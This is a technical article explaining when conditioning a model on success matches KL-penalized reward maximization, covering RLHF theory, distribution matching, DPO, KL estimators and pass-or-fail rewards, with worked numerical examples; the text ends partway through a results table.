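# Conditioning on success and maximizing reward with a KL penalty: when they produce the same behaviour

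## Background: two ways to ask a model for success

A developer can use either reinforcement learning or Bayesian conditioning to get good behaviour from a model. Reinforcement learning trains the model to choose actions that earn a high score, usually with a penalty for drifting away from how it behaved at the start. Bayesian conditioning revises a probability distribution after learning that some event has happened. In this case the event is success, so the developer asks how the original model would behave given that it succeeds, and tries to produce that behaviour every time. The best-known result from research on control as inference is that, under certain conditions, the two methods have the same optimum. This raises the question of whether conditioning on success defines a different distribution from the one a maximizer reaches, or is only a different way to reach it.

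### Terms and a running example

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a reward is a number that scores the result. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) says the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over chance events and the policy's possible actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are texts, because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt.

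The reference model is the distribution before anyone applies a reward. For a language model, it is normally a frozen copy of the network from before reinforcement learning. In a control problem, such as steering a robot arm, it is how the system moves when nobody steers it.

Take a prompt with only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.2 |
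| B | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The reference model produces A, the worst of the three, 70% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.39. A policy that maximizes only expected reward puts all its probability on C and scores 1.0, even though B is nearly as good, with a reward of 0.8, and the reference model produces C only 5% of the time.

The usual measure of how far that policy has moved from the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q||p) is the average of log(q/p) over outputs drawn from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The plain maximizer always produces C, which the reference model produces with probability 0.05, so its divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0 in natural logarithms. The measure is not symmetric, and in the other direction the divergence is infinite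 because the reference model mostly produces A and the maximizer never does.

### Success as an event

Bayes' rule turns a prior, the distribution before seeing the evidence, into a posterior, the distribution after seeing it. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, and then rescales the products to sum to 1. If the prior is the reference model's distribution over answers and the evidence is that the answer succeeded, the posterior is the distribution of answers given success.

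The likelihood is the missing piece. A reward of 0.8 is a score, and a score does not by itself fix any probability of success. Control as inference fills the gap with an invented yes/no event, the optimality variable O, whose probability rises with reward:

p(O=1 | x) = exp((r(x) − r_max)/β)

Here x is an answer, r(x) is its reward, and r_max is the highest reward any answer can get. The temperature β is a positive number that sets how sharply the probability falls as the reward drops.

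Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, uses the simpler exp(r) and assumes that rewards are negative. An assumption like this is necessary because the exponential of a positive number is greater than 1, and a probability can't be. With β = 1, exp(r/β) would assign A, B and C "probabilities" of 1.22, 2.23 and 2.72. Subtracting the maximum reward makes every exponent zero or negative, and the values become 0.45, 0.82 and 1. Levine notes that this works for any reward with an upper bound.

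The subtraction also leaves the posterior alone. It multiplies every likelihood by the same constant, exp(−r_max/β), and the rescaling step in Bayes' rule removes any constant that all the products share. What remains is

p(x | O=1) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where p₀ is the reference model and Z is whatever number makes the total 1. This is the tilted distribution: the reference model, reweighted by exponentiated reward. Levine points out that one can even drop the event O and treat exp(r) as a bare weight, with the same result.

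The absolute values of p(O=1 | x) therefore mean very little. Answer C "succeeds" with certainty only because it is the best answer available. Conditioning on success reweights the answers by the ratios of these values, which depend on the temperature β. Choosing a lower β makes "success" more demanding. At β = 1, the evidence favours B over A by a factor of exp(0.6), about 1.8. At β = 0.1, the factor is exp(6), about 400.

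The exponential form is also a choice. It is convenient because it turns the sum of rewards over a series of steps into a product, which is how the probabilities of separate events combine. Levine therefore attaches one optimality variable to each time step and conditions on all of them being true. An older construction scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and uses the reward itself as the probability of success. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, show that some well-known planning algorithms differ only in how they define this probability. The cross-entropy method treats a course of action as optimal if its reward exceeds a threshold, while model-predictive path-integral control uses the exponential. Each definition gives its own posterior, so a claim about "conditioning on success" is incomplete unless it specifies the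 likelihood.

### Which maximizer?

"Maximizer" is ambiguous as well. The word covers two different objectives, and a trained model need not be at the optimum of either.

The unpenalized maximizer optimizes only expected reward. In the running example, its policy outputs C with probability 1 regardless of the reference probabilities, so swapping the 0.70 and the 0.05 would not change the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse. They argue that it is not caused by a bad reward or poor exploration, because even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would be maximized by a model that repeats one text, or a handful of tied ones. They grant that there is a case for wanting only the single best output in translation or summarization, but reply that a model with a full distribution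 also measures its own uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often a poor one.

The KL-penalized maximizer has a second term in its objective:

expected reward − β × KL(policy || reference)

Moving all probability to C raises expected reward by 0.61 over the reference model but now also incurs a penalty of about 3.0 × β. Once β exceeds roughly 0.2, the plain maximizer's policy therefore scores lower than the reference model. This β is the same temperature as in the optimality variable, and Korbak and colleagues prove that the optimum of this objective is exactly the tilted distribution.

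Training, however, adjusts a network's parameters on a finite number of sampled texts and ends when the budget runs out or somebody stops it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference model, even though the objective has only one optimum for a fixed reward. For some experiments, they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β by at most 2% per update until the run settled there. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a given divergence.

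Korbak and colleagues usefully separate defining a target distribution from approximating it. The target is the distribution a method would reach with perfect optimization and unlimited model capacity. Either step can go wrong without the other. Conditioning and maximizing can likewise differ in their targets, or share a target and differ only in how they approximate it.

### History

The link between control and inference predates modern reinforcement learning. Levine traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how Kalman smoothing, an algorithm for estimating a system's hidden state from noisy measurements, also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

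Within reinforcement learning, an early step was Dayan and Hinton's *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (1997). Expectation-maximization fits a statistical model when part of the data is hidden. It alternates between estimating the hidden part from the current model and refitting the model to that estimate. Dayan and Hinton mapped a simple learning rule of Hinton's onto this method. In effect, applying the rule means estimating which actions probably led to a success and then making those actions more likely. They showed that, under certain circumstances, each application is guaranteed to raise the average return, even when it changes the parameters by a large amount. *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) generalized their framework and applied it to robots.

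Control theorists came to this through a computational problem. Finding the best action now requires the expected cost of everything that follows, which is intractable to compute in large, noisy systems. Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* identified a class of problems where the calculation becomes tractable, those in which control is penalized less in directions with more noise. For these problems, one can simulate many trajectories without any control and weight each by how well it ends. The weighted average of their initial random pushes is the optimal control, and the noise level acts as a temperature. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) dates the result to 2005 and traces the method back to work on quantum mechanics.

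Kappen also found that the idea is hard to apply when most unsteered trajectories fail. In one example, a particle must pass through one of two slits in a wall. Most unsteered trajectories hit the wall, and the cost estimated from 100,000 of them still had errors of up to about 6. With a sampler that guided the trajectories towards the slits, 100 were enough to reduce the largest error to about 0.1.

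*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) defines the cost of control as a KL divergence. The agent may choose any probabilities for the next state, but their divergence from the passive dynamics, which is the system's behaviour without control, is added to its cost. The optimal choice is the passive dynamics reweighted by the desirability of each next state, and the central equation of the problem becomes linear. Todorov's smallest example is a fair coin for which heads costs 1 and tails costs 0. Leaving the coin fair has an expected cost of 0.5. Rigging it to land tails every time removes that cost but adds a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, which is worse. The total cost is lowest, at about 0.38, when the coin lands heads 27% of the time.

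Kappen, Gomez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, extended the reweighting from single steps to whole trajectories. The optimal distribution over futures is the uncontrolled one multiplied by exponentiated costs and normalized. They tested this on a classic planning puzzle, piling blocks into a single stack. When the reward for stacking was large, the optimal controller built the stack. When the reward was smaller, it made no moves, because stacking no longer justified departing from the uncontrolled dynamics, whereas a conventional planner would have built the stack with either reward.

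Brian Ziebart's maximum-entropy models, from 2008 onwards, started instead from observed behaviour and were used to infer a reward function from it. They treat behaviour as random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. They have no special reference policy, so every action starts out equally likely. With a uniform reference, the KL penalty reduces to a bonus for entropy, which favours keeping the policy spread out.

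Levine's 2018 tutorial put these lines of work into one notation. Levine concluded that their derivations differ but their framework and objective are the same. The agreement is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, naive conditioning makes a policy too optimistic, and Levine gives a correction.

Researchers had by then applied the KL penalty to neural networks that generate sequences. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on existing melodies, froze a copy of it to serve as the prior policy, and then rewarded a second copy for obeying rules of music theory. They didn't maximize that reward alone because no hand-written reward captures what makes a tune pleasant. They also applied the method to molecules. Their simplest variant added the frozen network's log-probability to the reward, but the optimal policy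 for that objective is still deterministic and picks a single best note at each point. The full KL penalty also subtracts the log-probability under the policy being trained, so the optimal policy keeps some variety.

Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, extended the method to large language models and human judgement. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations, trained a reward model to predict the choices, and then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to tune a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 against that reward model. They used the penalty because it acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy near the texts on which the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because the human raters judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

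None of these reasons involves Bayes' rule. Three years later, the recipe was in wide use, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood" and offered the posterior as the explanation. Their argument has since become standard background, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reprints the proof in an appendix as a known result.

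## Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to GPT-2, using a reward model fitted to people's choices and a KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues prove in a few lines of algebra that the optimum of RLHF is the tilted distribution.

### The proof

Let q be any policy, p₀ the reference model and r the reward. The objective is

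J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q||p₀)

where E_q means the average over texts x drawn from q. The KL divergence is itself an average over texts drawn from q, so both terms fit under one average:

J(q) = E_q[r(x) − β log(q(x)/p₀(x))]

The reward r(x) is the same number as β log exp(r(x)/β). Writing it that way lets β come out in front and the logarithms merge:

J(q) = β E_q[log(p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / q(x))]

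The numerator is the tilted distribution before normalization. If p* is the tilted distribution, the numerator equals Z p*(x), and since Z is the same for every text, log Z comes out of the average:

J(q) = β [log Z − KL(q||p*)]

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum of J is β log Z, and only the policy p* reaches it.

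In the running example with β = 1, Z is 1.547 and log Z is 0.436. The reference model has no KL penalty, so its J equals its expected reward, 0.39. This is below log Z by 0.046, the model's divergence from p*. The policy that always produces C has J = 1 − 3.00 = −2.00, which is below log Z by 2.43, its divergence from p*.

Korbak and colleagues wrote only that J is proportional to the negative divergence. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) gave the exact identity, with its constant, in a second paper from the same year, *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They note that Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned this optimum in 2019 without deriving it.

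The identity holds for every q, so maximizing penalized reward and minimizing KL(q||p*) rank all policies in the same order. A neural network may be unable to represent p* exactly, but among the policies it can represent, the one with the highest penalized reward is still the one with the smallest KL(q||p*).

### Training as variational inference

Posteriors are often hard to use even when their formulas are simple. Computing p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) for one text takes one pass through the reference model and one through the reward model, but Z is a sum over every possible text. Variational inference avoids this sum. It searches a family of distributions that are easy to sample from for the member q with the smallest KL(q||posterior). Since log Z does not depend on q, the search can maximize J instead, which requires only samples from q and their scores. In RLHF, the family is every distribution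 the network can produce as its weights vary, and training performs the search.

Korbak and colleagues also derive the objective starting from p(O=1), the probability that a text from the reference model succeeds. They assume that β = 1 and that rewards are never positive. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so J(q) can never exceed log p(O=1). This makes J(q) an evidence lower bound. In the running example, after subtracting the maximum reward of 1, the reference model succeeds with probability 0.57, whose logarithm is −0.56. Its J is 0.39 − 1 = −0.61, and the difference between the two values is again its divergence from p*.

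### What β does to the posterior

The same three answers give very different posteriors at different temperatures:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.687 | 0.260 | 0.053 | 0.40 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.553 | 0.360 | 0.088 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.402 | 0.595 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

At β = 1, the worst answer is still the most likely. B overtakes A when β falls below about 0.58, and C overtakes B below about 0.12. At β = 0.01, the posterior gives B a probability of about one in a hundred million, which for any practical purpose is the unpenalized maximizer's policy. (With pass-or-fail rewards the limit is less drastic, because many answers tie for best.)

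This makes "Bayesian" an awkward description. In ordinary inference, a likelihood comes from some account of how the evidence arises, and then somebody observes the evidence. Here the developer stipulates that O happened, without anyone observing it, and decides how strong that evidence is by choosing β. Cutting β from 1 to 0.1 raises every likelihood to the tenth power, which is equivalent to conditioning on ten independent successes of the same answer. Counting one observation ten times would be a mistake in ordinary inference, but here it is just a result of tuning a hyperparameter. In their paper on distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues themselves describe β as "without a clear meaning".

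In some cases the likelihood is more than a stipulation. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r) is then the probability that the text is inoffensive, and p* is the reference model conditioned on inoffensiveness. Rewards learned from human comparisons come close to this. They are usually learned with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers text x to text y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The odds of preferring x are therefore exp(r(x) − r(y)), and tilting at β = 1 multiplies the probability of x relative to y by these odds. If the rewards in the running example came from such a model, people would prefer B to A 65% of the time, or with odds of 1.8 to 1, and tilting would multiply B's probability relative to A's by 1.8. A would still be the likelier answer,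 because it is 2.8 times as likely as B under the reference model. At any other β, tilting uses a power of the odds that the raters' behaviour does not justify.

In the 2022 paper, the evidence is the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), a doctoral thesis that reworks the paper, changes this to the assumption that the model is optimal at trading off reward against fit to the prior. The new wording describes the training better, but it puts the prior into the evidence as well, which makes "evidence" almost another name for the objective.

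The Bayesian reading explains the form of the penalty. Someone who wants this posterior, but can only sample from a network and score the samples, arrives at the objective of reward minus β KL(q||p₀) without having to justify the penalty as a precaution.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge some limits of their account. It gives little guidance on choosing hyperparameters. It also takes the reward as given, although reward models have exploitable errors and are trained on the judgments of annotators who disagree. In two well-known projects, annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. Finally, the account does not explain why expected reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

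Part of that last pattern follows from the tilted distribution. For a slight tilt, the gain in expected reward is approximately √(2 × V × KL), where V is the variance of the reward under p₀. In the running example at β = 1, this formula gives a gain of 0.092, and the actual gain is 0.096. But the formula describes the optima at different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues tracked models during training. Those models need not pass through the optima.

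### The double dissociation argument

Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They call their argument a double dissociation, a pattern of evidence in which each of two factors occurs without the other. They cite work on translation, summarization, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and code generation in which maximizing reward without the penalty made the text less fluent or less varied. Their example of minimizing divergence without reinforcement learning is generative distributional control, which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman published in 2021 and which gets comparable results. They conclude that divergence minimization, rather than reward maximization, "seems to account for" the success of RLHF.

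This can't be right as a claim about the penalized objective. J(q) and −KL(q||p*) differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so no experiment could vary one while holding the other fixed, and if one explains the success, the other does too.

The argument can still treat the penalty and the reward as two ingredients, but then its two halves do not remove matching parts. The first half removes the penalty, while the second removes reinforcement learning but keeps the preferences, which are part of the target distribution in generative distributional control. Removing the preferences as well would leave a model minimizing its divergence from p₀, which it would do best by staying as it was. Minimizing a divergence also does not prevent collapse. At β = 0.01 the target itself has collapsed onto C, and a perfect divergence minimizer would reproduce it. A spread-out target does prevent collapse,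 but whether one should want such a target is a separate dispute.

Always giving the best answer maximizes any fixed reward, so a fixed reward cannot have a spread-out distribution as its only optimum. The penalized objective can be rewritten as the average of a modified reward, r(x) + β log p₀(x) − β log q(x), but this reward changes whenever the policy q does. Korbak concludes in the thesis that the rewritten objective is not a standard reinforcement learning objective.

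Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can still optimize the KL-penalized objective, as Korbak and colleagues explain in the distribution-matching paper. When a reward depends on the policy's own parameters, its gradient has an extra term that ordinary policy-gradient methods leave out. For the KL penalty, that term is −β times the average of the gradient of log q(x), and this average is always zero because probabilities sum to 1.

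In *RLHF without RL*, Panchenko gives a different reason to doubt the label. During RLHF, the model's environment is the model itself, and the training acquires no new data. New information enters only when developers train the reward model, and that training is supervised learning.

Later experiments also weaken the first half of the argument. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the outputs of code snippets from their inputs, or the reverse. Of the settings they compared, the one with no KL penalty had the highest accuracy on held-out problems. Accuracy doesn't measure variety, so the model may well have concentrated on fewer answers, but it did not degenerate in the sense the argument requires.

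### Matching a distribution directly

In generative distributional control, the developer first defines a target distribution by specifying a non-negative score P(x) for every text x. The target is p(x) = P(x)/Z, where Z is the normalizing constant. Training then minimizes the forward KL divergence KL(p||q), where q is the model being trained, whereas RLHF minimizes the reverse divergence KL(q||p*) to its own target p*.

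The forward divergence is an average over texts from the target, which nobody can sample from directly. The algorithm, called distributional policy gradient, samples from the current policy instead and weights each text by P(x)/q(x), so that texts the policy produces too rarely count for more. The resulting update looks like a policy-gradient step with P(x)/q(x) as the reward, but Korbak and colleagues show that it does not maximize that reward. The average reward over texts drawn from q is the sum of P(x), which is Z for any policy that gives every text some probability, so there is nothing to maximize.

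Both kinds of update are noisy, and they are similar enough to share a standard remedy from reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline from the reward. The baseline is usually the policy's average reward, and its equivalent here is Z. Since Z does not change as the policy changes, the algorithm can estimate it from samples collected throughout training. In experiments on controlling the topic, sentiment and gender balance of generated text, adding this baseline made training more stable, especially with small batches, and the generated text satisfied the constraints better.

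If the network can represent the target exactly, forward and reverse KL have the same optimum. If it cannot, they lead to different approximations of it. In the running example at β = 0.1, the target is (0.003, 0.402, 0.595). Suppose the network can produce only two policies. One gives C a probability of 0.998 and splits the rest between the other two answers, and the other gives each answer one third.

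| Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always C | 0.51 | 2.11 |
| One third each | 1.34 | 0.41 |

Reverse KL favours the first policy, which almost never gives the bad answer but also almost never gives B. Forward KL favours the second, which still gives both good answers but gives A a third of the time. A developer who says only that the model "approximates the posterior" leaves open which of these mistakes it will make.

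Distribution matching also allows targets for the model's output as a whole, such as Korbak and colleagues' example of a model half of whose texts mention women. Reward maximization with a KL penalty can meet this target too. Korbak and colleagues say that reward maximization cannot express it because it scores one text at a time, which is true without the penalty but too strong with it. Suppose 20% of the reference model's texts mention women. With β = 1 and a reward of log 4 for each text that does, their weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8, equal to the weight of the others, so the tilted distribution is balanced. It is also the closest balanced distribution to the reference model in reverse KL. However, a developer using rewards has to know the 20% figure to find the right reward, while generative distributional control computes the weight from the constraint.

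*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the expected-reward objective and describes the KL penalty as a counteracting force that needs careful tuning. It instead proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability under the policy, so that the policy ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their reward. If the algorithm holds the divided reward fixed while computing each update, this is the distributional policy gradient with P(x) = r(x). In the running example, it leads to (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), whatever the reference model's probabilities. A KL term can then pull the policy towards the reference model, but it is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

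### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the tilted distribution also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z

so any policy is the optimum for some reward, and one can read that reward off the policy's probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on this in 2023. The obstacle is log Z, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in the difference log Z cancels.

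DPO therefore skips the reward model. For each pair in which a person preferred x to y, it adjusts the policy q to raise

log σ(β log(q(x)/p₀(x)) − β log(q(y)/p₀(y)))

This is a classification problem, and training on it requires no sampling from the model. The inversion holds in the running example. At β = 0.1, log(p*/p₀) is 0.476 for B and −5.524 for A. The difference is 6.0, and multiplying it by β gives 0.6, the gap between their rewards.

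DPO is "offline" because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while RLHF is "online" because it trains on fresh samples from the policy, scored by the reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two have the same optima under idealized conditions: the optimization is perfect, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, and the network can represent the best policies. Even without these conditions, online training seems pointless on information-theoretic grounds. The reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses, so it can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any, and neither can sampling from the policy.

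### Same optimum, different results

Yet online training usually works better than offline training. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues made the two methods as similar as they could. They trained Pythia language models to summarize posts, using a public dataset of human comparisons. The offline version was plain DPO. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting checkpoint, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst summaries for each prompt. Only the training pairs differed between the two versions, which used the same loss and hyperparameters. GPT-4o then judged each model's summaries against summaries written by people.

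A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline, two passes over the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online, from the starting point | 56.1 | 60.8 |
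| Online, from the offline model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the same number of training steps, online training is about six points ahead. In a separate experiment that varied the amount of data, the earlier version of the paper reports a gap of 10 to 12 points.

Several explanations for the advantage of online training do not fit the results. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's score only from 56.1 to 56.6, but more redundant samples should have helped further if they simply made optimization easier. When all the comparisons came from one model, online training still improved the offline model from 56.8 to 65.2, but the advantage should have shrunk if it came from reward models benefiting from more varied data. Better control of the KL divergence may contribute, but the gap remained even though both arms used the same regularizer.

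Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions. A reward model can therefore find a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and the online stage then searches only policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO searches all policies. The inversion formula guarantees that every reward has a matching policy, but finding that policy from the reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem, so the policy can be much more complicated to learn.

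If this is right, the gap between offline and online training should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Two experiments tested this. The first used two-word summaries, where there is little to plan. Offline training scored 21.9 and further online training scored 23.2. The second replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a judge can only compute it by knowing the reference. Offline training scored 0.354 and online training scored 0.352.

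Both results fit the prediction and are the best reason to take it seriously. But all the experiments used small models on summarization, and shortening a summary to two words changes more than how hard it is to write. Swamy and colleagues claim only to have found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. The experiments show more firmly that a proof of equal optima is a poor guide to which method will do better on a finite dataset.

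### When the code optimizes something else

The equivalence proof assumes that training follows the gradient of J. Whether it does so depends on how the software estimates the penalty. The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible texts, so programs estimate it from sampled texts, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Shah and colleagues compare two common estimators. K1 is log(q/p₀), where q and p₀ are the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. K3 is p₀/q − 1 − log(p₀/q), which is never negative and varies less between samples. Both give the right divergence on average.

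An estimate of the KL penalty can be correct on average and still give an incorrect gradient. Changing the network's parameters changes both the estimate for each text and which texts the policy produces, and in general the correct gradient must include both effects. If a program subtracts the estimate from the reward, the update includes only the effect of changing which texts the policy produces. If it adds the estimate to the loss, the function that training minimizes, the update includes only the effect of changing the estimate for each text.

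| Estimator | Where it goes | Average effect on the update | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | The stated penalty | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | None | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | The stated penalty minus a forward KL penalty | Collapses |
| K3 | Loss | A forward KL penalty for each token | Stable |

K1 in the reward is correct because the missing effect averages to zero. K1 in the loss has only that effect, so it adds noise and no penalty. With K3 in the reward, the average update also pushes up the forward KL divergence from the reference model. That divergence has no upper limit and grows as the policy gives less probability to texts that the reference model would produce, so it is not surprising that these runs collapsed.

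GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses K3 in the loss. This trains stably but towards a different target, so further training would not correct the difference. If each answer in the running example is a single token, the policy maximizes expected reward minus β KL(p₀||q), and the optimum is q(x) = β p₀(x)/(λ − r(x)), where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 1 this gives (0.540, 0.359, 0.101), close to the tilted distribution. At β = 0.1 it gives (0.087, 0.121, 0.792), where the tilted distribution is (0.003, 0.402, 0.595). The bad answer is about thirty times as likely as under the tilted distribution, and B has lost most of its probability, mainly to C.

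Shah and colleagues measured the practical effect by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Both models did better with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training did not cover. For Llama, it was about 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient, and those versions also beat K3 in the loss in a further test on Qwen.

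They could not explain the advantage. They tracked the models' entropy and forward KL divergence from the reference model during training, and neither accounted for it. Performance also rose as β fell, so the better scores are evidence only that an accurate penalty did less harm than an inaccurate one, not that the tilted distribution is the right target for these tasks.

The penalty did help when training was asynchronous, with samples from versions of the policy several updates old. Large training runs often work this way to save time. None of the four configurations in the table gives the correct gradient in this setting, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized runs that became unstable without a penalty.

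## Pass-or-fail rewards and the training of reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers, coding tasks with unit tests, or theorems that need a formal proof. This program, called the verifier, gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

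With this reward, conditioning on success needs no invented optimality variable, because success is an event a program can observe. Deleting every answer that fails and rescaling the rest gives the filtered model. Suppose B and C pass and A fails in the running example. The reference model then passes 30% of the time, and dividing 0.25 and 0.05 by 0.30 gives the filtered model (0, 0.833, 0.167). B is still five times as likely as C, because passing is equal evidence for both.

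### A tie, and how the KL penalty breaks it

The expected value of a pass-or-fail reward is the pass rate. A policy that always gives B scores 1, as do a policy that always gives C, the filtered model, and every other mixture of B and C. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from this tie. The plain maximizer had one best answer with graded rewards, but here it has infinitely many optimal policies, and nothing in the objective favours one over another.

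The KL penalty breaks the tie. Let s be the reference model's pass rate and f the filtered model. On every passing answer, the reference probability is s × f(x), so for any policy q that always passes,

KL(q||p₀) = KL(q||f) + log(1/s)

The last term is the same for all such policies, and the other term is zero only when q is the filtered model. So the filtered model is the closest to the reference model among policies that never fail. In the running example, its divergence is log(1/0.30), or 1.20, compared with 1.39 for always giving B and 3.00 for always giving C.

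As β falls towards zero, the tilted distribution puts less probability on failures and converges to the filtered model. When β is exactly zero, the penalty disappears and the objective has no unique optimum, because all models that always succeed are again tied for the highest expected reward.

Pass-or-fail rewards also make β easier to interpret. Tilting multiplies the weight of every passing answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the failures alone, so the odds of passing grow by the same factor. If m is the pass rate of the tilted distribution, then

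m/(1 − m) = exp(1/β) × s/(1 − s)

and a developer who wants a particular pass rate can solve for β:

β = 1 / [log(m/(1 − m)) + log((1 − s)/s)]

Dymetman works this out for a target of 90%. The row for 30% is the running example.

| Reference pass rate | β for a 90% target |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.228 |
| 30% | 0.328 |
| 50% | 0.455 |
| 90% | infinite (no training needed) |

At β = 0.328, the tilted distribution in the running example is (0.10, 0.75, 0.15). With the same β, a weaker or stronger model would have a different target pass rate, so Dymetman recommends choosing the target pass rate m and deriving β from it. This requires an estimate of s, which can come from a batch of samples from the reference model. The formula applies to each problem separately, but training normally uses one β for problems of very different difficulty.

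### The price of a failure

Training can't skip the tilted distribution and minimize KL(q||f), the reverse KL to the filtered model itself, because that divergence is infinite for every language model q. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, while the filtered model gives failing texts none, and a single such text makes the divergence infinite. Even the tilted distribution has infinite reverse KL to the filtered model, although in practice nobody could tell the two apart at β = 0.1 in the running example. There, the tilted distribution fails about once in 9,400 answers, and its forward KL from the filtered model is 0.0001.

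We can therefore infer little about behaviour from the infinity, although it does rule out one training objective. It is the extreme case of an imbalance that exists at every small β, where failures are penalized heavily and ignoring a correct answer is penalized very little. At β = 0.001, a common setting, a policy that gives B and C in exactly the filtered proportions but produces A once in a thousand times has a penalized reward of 0.9978. A policy that always gives B scores higher, at 0.9986, even though it never gives C, the other correct answer.

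This matters only when the network can't represent the tilted distribution or training has not reached it yet, because the mixture with the failures filtered out scores 0.9988, higher than both.

### An experiment with 27 sequences

Dymetman tested this on a problem small enough to compute exactly. Each output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The verifier passes the nine whose first and last tokens match. The reference model has slightly uneven random probabilities, and its outputs pass about 35% of the time.

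The policy being trained belongs to a restricted class in which the third token depends only on the second. Such a policy has forgotten the first token by the time it has to match it, so it can't represent the filtered model. Dymetman maximized penalized reward by gradient ascent, starting from the reference model, with exact gradients and no sampling noise:

| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
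|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

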